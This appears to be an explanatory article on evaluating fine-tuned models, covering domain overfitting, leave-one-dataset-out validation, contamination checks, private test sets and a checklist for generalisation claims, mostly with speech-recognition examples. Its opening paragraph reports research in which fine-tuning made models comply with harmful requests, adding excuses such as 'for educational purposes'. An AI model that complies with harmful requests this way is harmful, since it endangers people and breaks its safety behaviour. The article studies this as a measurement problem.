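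Fine-tuning can raise a model's test scores while causing harmful changes that those tests don't detect. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on long maths reasoning raised scores in programming and science, but it also made three base models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. After the training, 67% of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests contained excuses for answering, such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6% for the base model. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning gave 31%.

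## Choosing validation data and checking a claim

Developers often miss the performance losses that fine-tuning causes on other datasets because they usually choose between models using a random slice of the training datasets. Like a test split from the same dataset, this slice does not reveal domain overfitting. A developer who expects the model to be used on data from other sources should keep at least one whole dataset out of training and validate on it.

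### Internal test clips that picked the wrong model

To compare versions of the Turkish speech recogniser, Gündüz built internal tests of 120 clips each. One stood in for the leaderboard's private noisy recordings, but its clips came from a broadcast collection that also supplied training data. On this test, the version with the most varied training mixture had a word error rate of 7.52%, against 7.79% for unmodified Whisper large v3 and 8.00% for unmodified turbo, its base model. The other team's FLEURS benchmark left out large v3, so the fair comparison is with unmodified turbo, which did better than Gündüz's version there.

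For a later model, fine-tuned from large v3, Gündüz set aside 4,181 YouTube clips, 35 times as many as before. The larger sample did not fix the problem, because the clips again came from a corpus that also supplied training data.

| Base model and test | Fine-tuned | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo, 120 clips from a training source | 7.52 | 8.00 |
| Turbo, another team's benchmark | 12.24 | 10.92 |
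| Large v3, 4,181 clips from a training source | 17.06 | 20.28 |
| Large v3, 715 FLEURS clips kept out of training | 8.34 | 8.26 |

The difference in the last row is too small to count as a reversal, but the 3.2-point gain on YouTube clips had disappeared. More clips of the same kind would not have helped, because they only reduce the random error in a score. The clips accurately measured the fine-tuned large v3's improvement on that kind of YouTube speech, but they could not show how it would do on anything else. The tests also differ in speakers and content, so the experiment does not prove that the shared source alone caused the discrepancy.

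When Gündüz repeated the run for longer, over all the training data, the advantage on YouTube clips grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points, measured with a simpler decoding method. The error rate on FLEURS did not measurably change, which a developer who looked only at the YouTube clips would have missed.

Gündüz found a similar case in another team's work on Kazakh. That team trained and validated a model on Common Voice and FLEURS. The model had the study's best error rate on FLEURS, 7.1%, but its error rate on the KSC2 collection was 13.8%, compared with 9.3% for a model trained on KSC2. The team could not have detected this target drop of 4.5 points with its validation data.

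### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer with several datasets can hold out each in turn. Suppose the developer has reviews of hotels, phones, books and restaurants, wants a model for some fifth kind of review, and has to choose between long and short training. The procedure for each option is:

1. Train on phones, books and restaurants, and test on hotels.
2. Do the same three more times, leaving out phones, then books, then restaurants.
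3. Average the four scores.

The developer picks the option with the better average and uses it to train a final model on all four datasets. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Dataset left out | Long training | Short training |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 84 | 86 |
| Phones | 68 | 74 |
| Books | 80 | 81 |
| Restaurants | 88 | 87 |
| Average | 80 | 82 |
| Random slices of all four, for comparison | 91 | 89 |

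Validating on random slices of the data favours long training, while validating on whole held-out datasets favours short training. Both training lengths do far worse on a new dataset than on the random slices. But four datasets are a small sample. The 95% interval for the two-point difference runs from about −2.7 to 6.7, and the interval for the average of 82 extends 9.5 points on each side. Datasets that share an origin should be held out together, which makes the sample even smaller.

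The average of 82 is also slightly too high as a forecast, because the developer picked the better of two results. To avoid this bias, the developer can set hotels aside, choose the option by leaving out phones, books and restaurants in turn, train on all three with that option, and only then test on hotels. With 20 options, repeating this for each of the four datasets takes 244 training runs, compared with 84 for random slices.

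### How the selection rule changes the winner

When researchers compare methods for unseen domains, the way they choose each method's settings can decide which method looks best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including ordinary pooled training, on seven groups of image datasets. Their testbed, DomainBed, leaves out one domain of each group as the target and trains on the rest. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and selected one under each of three validation rules: using random slices of the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, or using a slice of the target itself. They do not consider the last rule a valid way to compare methods, because it uses the target, but it indicates how much a better selection rule could help.

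The table gives average accuracy for ordinary pooled training and three of the special methods. CORAL and MMD train the network to produce similar features for every domain, and IRM trains it to produce features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

| Method | Random slices | One domain left out | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
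| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Of the nine methods, CORAL had the best average with random slices, and MMD had the best with the other two rules. IRM was eighth with random slices and second with target data. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule, so the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of method. A paper that tuned IRM on target data and ordinary training on random slices would report a 2.2-point gain for IRM. When both are tuned on random slices, IRM is a point behind ordinary training.

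Much of the reshuffling comes from one group, Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. IRM scored 51.8 on it when validated on random slices and 70.2 when validated on target data. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average with target data is the lowest of the nine. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the apparent weakness of validating by leaving out one domain. For ordinary training, that rule is 3.2 points worse than random slices when Colored MNIST is included and 0.8 points worse when it is not.

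Random slices are still common, and most studies on recognising human activities from sensor data use them, according to the benchmark *HAROOD* (2025). Recent evidence gives little reason to expect better settings from the rule that needs more compute. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) trained a small pretrained image network with 64 combinations of settings on two groups of datasets and used the target scores to design a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 combinations that score best on random slices, then picks the one with the highest average score on left-out training domains minus the standard deviation between those domains.

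Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two new groups with 14 target domains. It beat random slices by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. All 14 combinations it chose looked more robust on the left-out training domains than those chosen with random slices, but only five did better on the target domain, and nine did worse. Repeated training runs of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on one group and 1.2 on the other, far more than the average gain.

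One likely reason is that each trial model in the leave-one-out procedure trains on fewer domains than the final model, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. The available domains may also differ from one another in ways that have little to do with the target. Zaveri did not distinguish between these explanations. The study used one small network and very short training, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

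Zaveri's and Gündüz's results are compatible. Zaveri's candidates for a given target all trained on the same data, so random slices gave none of them an obvious advantage. Gündüz compared a base model with a fine-tuned model that had trained on the validation source, so the slice favoured the fine-tuned one. Random slices are therefore a reasonable, easy way to tune settings such as the learning rate when all the candidates share their training data. Whole held-out datasets are necessary for comparing models with different training data, including a fine-tuned model with its base, and for reporting how a model does on new data.

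### Which public test sets predict results elsewhere

A developer who can't get deployment data has to rely on public test sets, and some may be better substitutes than others. Likhomanenko and colleagues tested this with their speech models. For each public test set, they fitted a line that predicts a model's average error rate on their in-house videos from its error rate on that test set. TED talks were the best predictor, with an r² of 0.9, and Common Voice was the worst, with an r² of 0.2.

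The low r² for Common Voice depends on one model. The recogniser trained on Common Voice had the second-best score of six on its own test set, 15.4%, but the second-worst average on the videos, about 70%. For scores obtained without a language model, the r² for Common Voice is again about 0.2 with all six models, but 0.83 when that recogniser is excluded. A test set is a poor predictor for a model trained on the same dataset, although TED talks predict equally well with or without the model trained on them.

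The analysis used only six models, and two of them largely determine the fitted line. Those two, trained on newspaper readings and on Common Voice, had error rates above 40% on TED talks and around 70% on the videos, while the other four did far better on both. The result shows that TED talks could separate failing recognisers from working ones, but not that they could rank today's leading systems, whose error rates differ by a point or less. All six models also shared one architecture, and the videos were the only target in the analysis. When the researchers fitted all seven test sets together, they had more variables than models, so a perfect fit was guaranteed and uninformative. They asked for a larger study and advised others to report results on several public datasets, including TED talks.

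More recent results also show that a test can rank models well overall without identifying the best one. Gündüz ranked 18 Turkish speech recognisers by their scores on clean media speech and then on FLEURS clips with added noise and compression. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but the leader on media speech fell to fifth, and unmodified large v3 rose to second. In Zaveri's development data, average scores on left-out training domains had a correlation of 0.82 with target performance across the 64 combinations. Selecting by those scores gave a combination that was, on average, 2.1 points worse than the best one. Scores on random slices had a correlation of 0.87, and selecting by them gave an average loss of 0.9 points.

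A developer with even an hour or two of labelled target data can repeat the regression with current models, leaving out any trained on the public dataset in question. It is safest to use the public sets to discard weak models and the target data to choose among the rest.

### Checking for contamination

Public test sets lose their value if their examples leak into training data. A developer who has the training data can search it for test examples. Before the final Turkish run, Gündüz reduced all transcripts to a common format, removed training clips whose text matched text in two of the leaderboard's test sets, dropped FLEURS altogether, and compared audio file names to find duplicates. In a trial build, these rules removed 15,792 clips and left about 411,000. A last automatic check stops the training run if any overlap remains.

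Comparing the text of training and test data does not detect speakers who appear in both. The Common Voice test set on the Turkish leaderboard shares speakers with the Common Voice training part. Gündüz's winning entry was trained on 57 hours of that part, so first place on that test set is weak evidence of transfer.

If the training data are secret, outsiders can only look for signs in the model's behaviour. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, ran four such tests on 11 models from the Open ASR Leaderboard, using wrong transcripts, silenced words, spelling conventions and synthetic voices. These tests resemble the probes of Lebryk and colleagues. Most models failed at least one test, but different models failed different tests, so passing one is not enough to clear a model.

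Srivastav and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination. They compare each model's scores across several datasets to spot any that are suspiciously high. Every category also includes at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. The cleanest test uses recordings or texts created after the model finished training.

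### Private test sets and their costs

Some benchmark maintainers keep part of their test data private. In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private sets to the Open ASR Leaderboard, with about 30 hours of English speech from the data vendors Appen and DataoceanAI. The sets cover read speech and conversation in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit a model with its scores on the public sets, and the maintainers verify those scores and run the private tests themselves. The maintainers publish averages, for example for conversation or for non-American accents, but no score for any single set, so that developers cannot tune a model to one vendor or accent.

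Private test sets help identify models that have overfitted to public ones, but they are less effective if a developer has trained on similar data. Results on the Turkish leaderboard's private recordings were the first sign that Gündüz's winning entry had become worse than its base model. Appen and DataoceanAI sell speech data to the companies whose models the leaderboard ranks. Hugging Face asked both not to sell these recordings, but acknowledges that other data from the same vendor could still help a model. Using two vendors limits this advantage.

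Keeping a test set private makes results harder to reproduce. Only the maintainer can test models on the Turkish private set, so Gündüz could not test the later models on it. Gündüz treated its score as a warning and looked for the same loss on public data, which is a good way to use any private score. Outsiders also cannot correct a private set. Researchers found the mistakes in VoxPopuli's transcripts only because they could listen to the recordings.

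Retrieval has the same problem. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a benchmark with both open and private datasets from fields such as law, finance and health care, because existing benchmarks were poor measures of performance on unseen data. As of July 2026, the maintainers had temporarily removed the column of private scores, according to the benchmark's public page, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*. Researchers can easily run only the open datasets themselves. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), for example, reports results on only the 16 open datasets, so its scores lack the protection that private datasets would give. InfoQ's report on the benchmark (2025) passed on the advice to use your own tests if you can.

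### A checklist for published claims

A reader can check a claim that a model generalises by asking seven questions:

1. Does the comparison include the base model? A fine-tuned model and its unmodified base should run on every test set with the same decoding and scoring.
2. Did the models train on the same amount of data? If not, an apparent benefit of variety, or of a new method, may come from size.
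3. How hard is the target? The paper should give the score of a well-trained model that has seen target data.
4. How did the researchers choose settings, and did every method get the same rule and the same number of attempts?
5. Did they check for contamination, including shared speakers or patients and the base model's own training data?
6. Does at least one test dataset come from a source that played no part in training, validation or the design of the method?
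7. Does the advantage exceed the variation between training runs, and does it hold on most datasets? Oh compared the top 20 models on the Open ASR Leaderboard in pairs, and in 46% of the pairs the model with the better average failed at least one of the three checks for size, consistency and stability of the lead.

Gündüz's final Turkish model is a useful test case because the paper documents its weak points. Gündüz claims that the model, fine-tuned from large v3 on 875 hours of speech and averaged over three checkpoints, beats its base model on three test sets and matches it on FLEURS.

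| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Unmodified large v3 ran on all four test sets with the same software |
| Size | No | The new model differs from the earlier fine-tunes in base model, data and settings as well as hours |
| Target difficulty | Partly | The base model's scores give a reference, but no model trained on FLEURS does |
| Selection rule | Yes | Gündüz fixed the rule for accepting a model before training |
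| Contamination | Partly | Gündüz searched the fine-tuning data, but outsiders cannot search Whisper's |
| Independent data | No | Three test sets share sources with the training data, and FLEURS validation clips decided when to stop |
| Variation | Partly | The gains on the three sets clearly exceed sampling error, but there was only one main training run |

Fine-tuning helped on speech from the sources in the training data and did no measurable harm on Wikipedia sentences read aloud. This evidence is too narrow to support the claim that the model generalises. Gündüz reaches much the same conclusion and says a stronger claim would need a Turkish dataset with no role in training, early stopping or design, ideally with an outside team doing the scoring.
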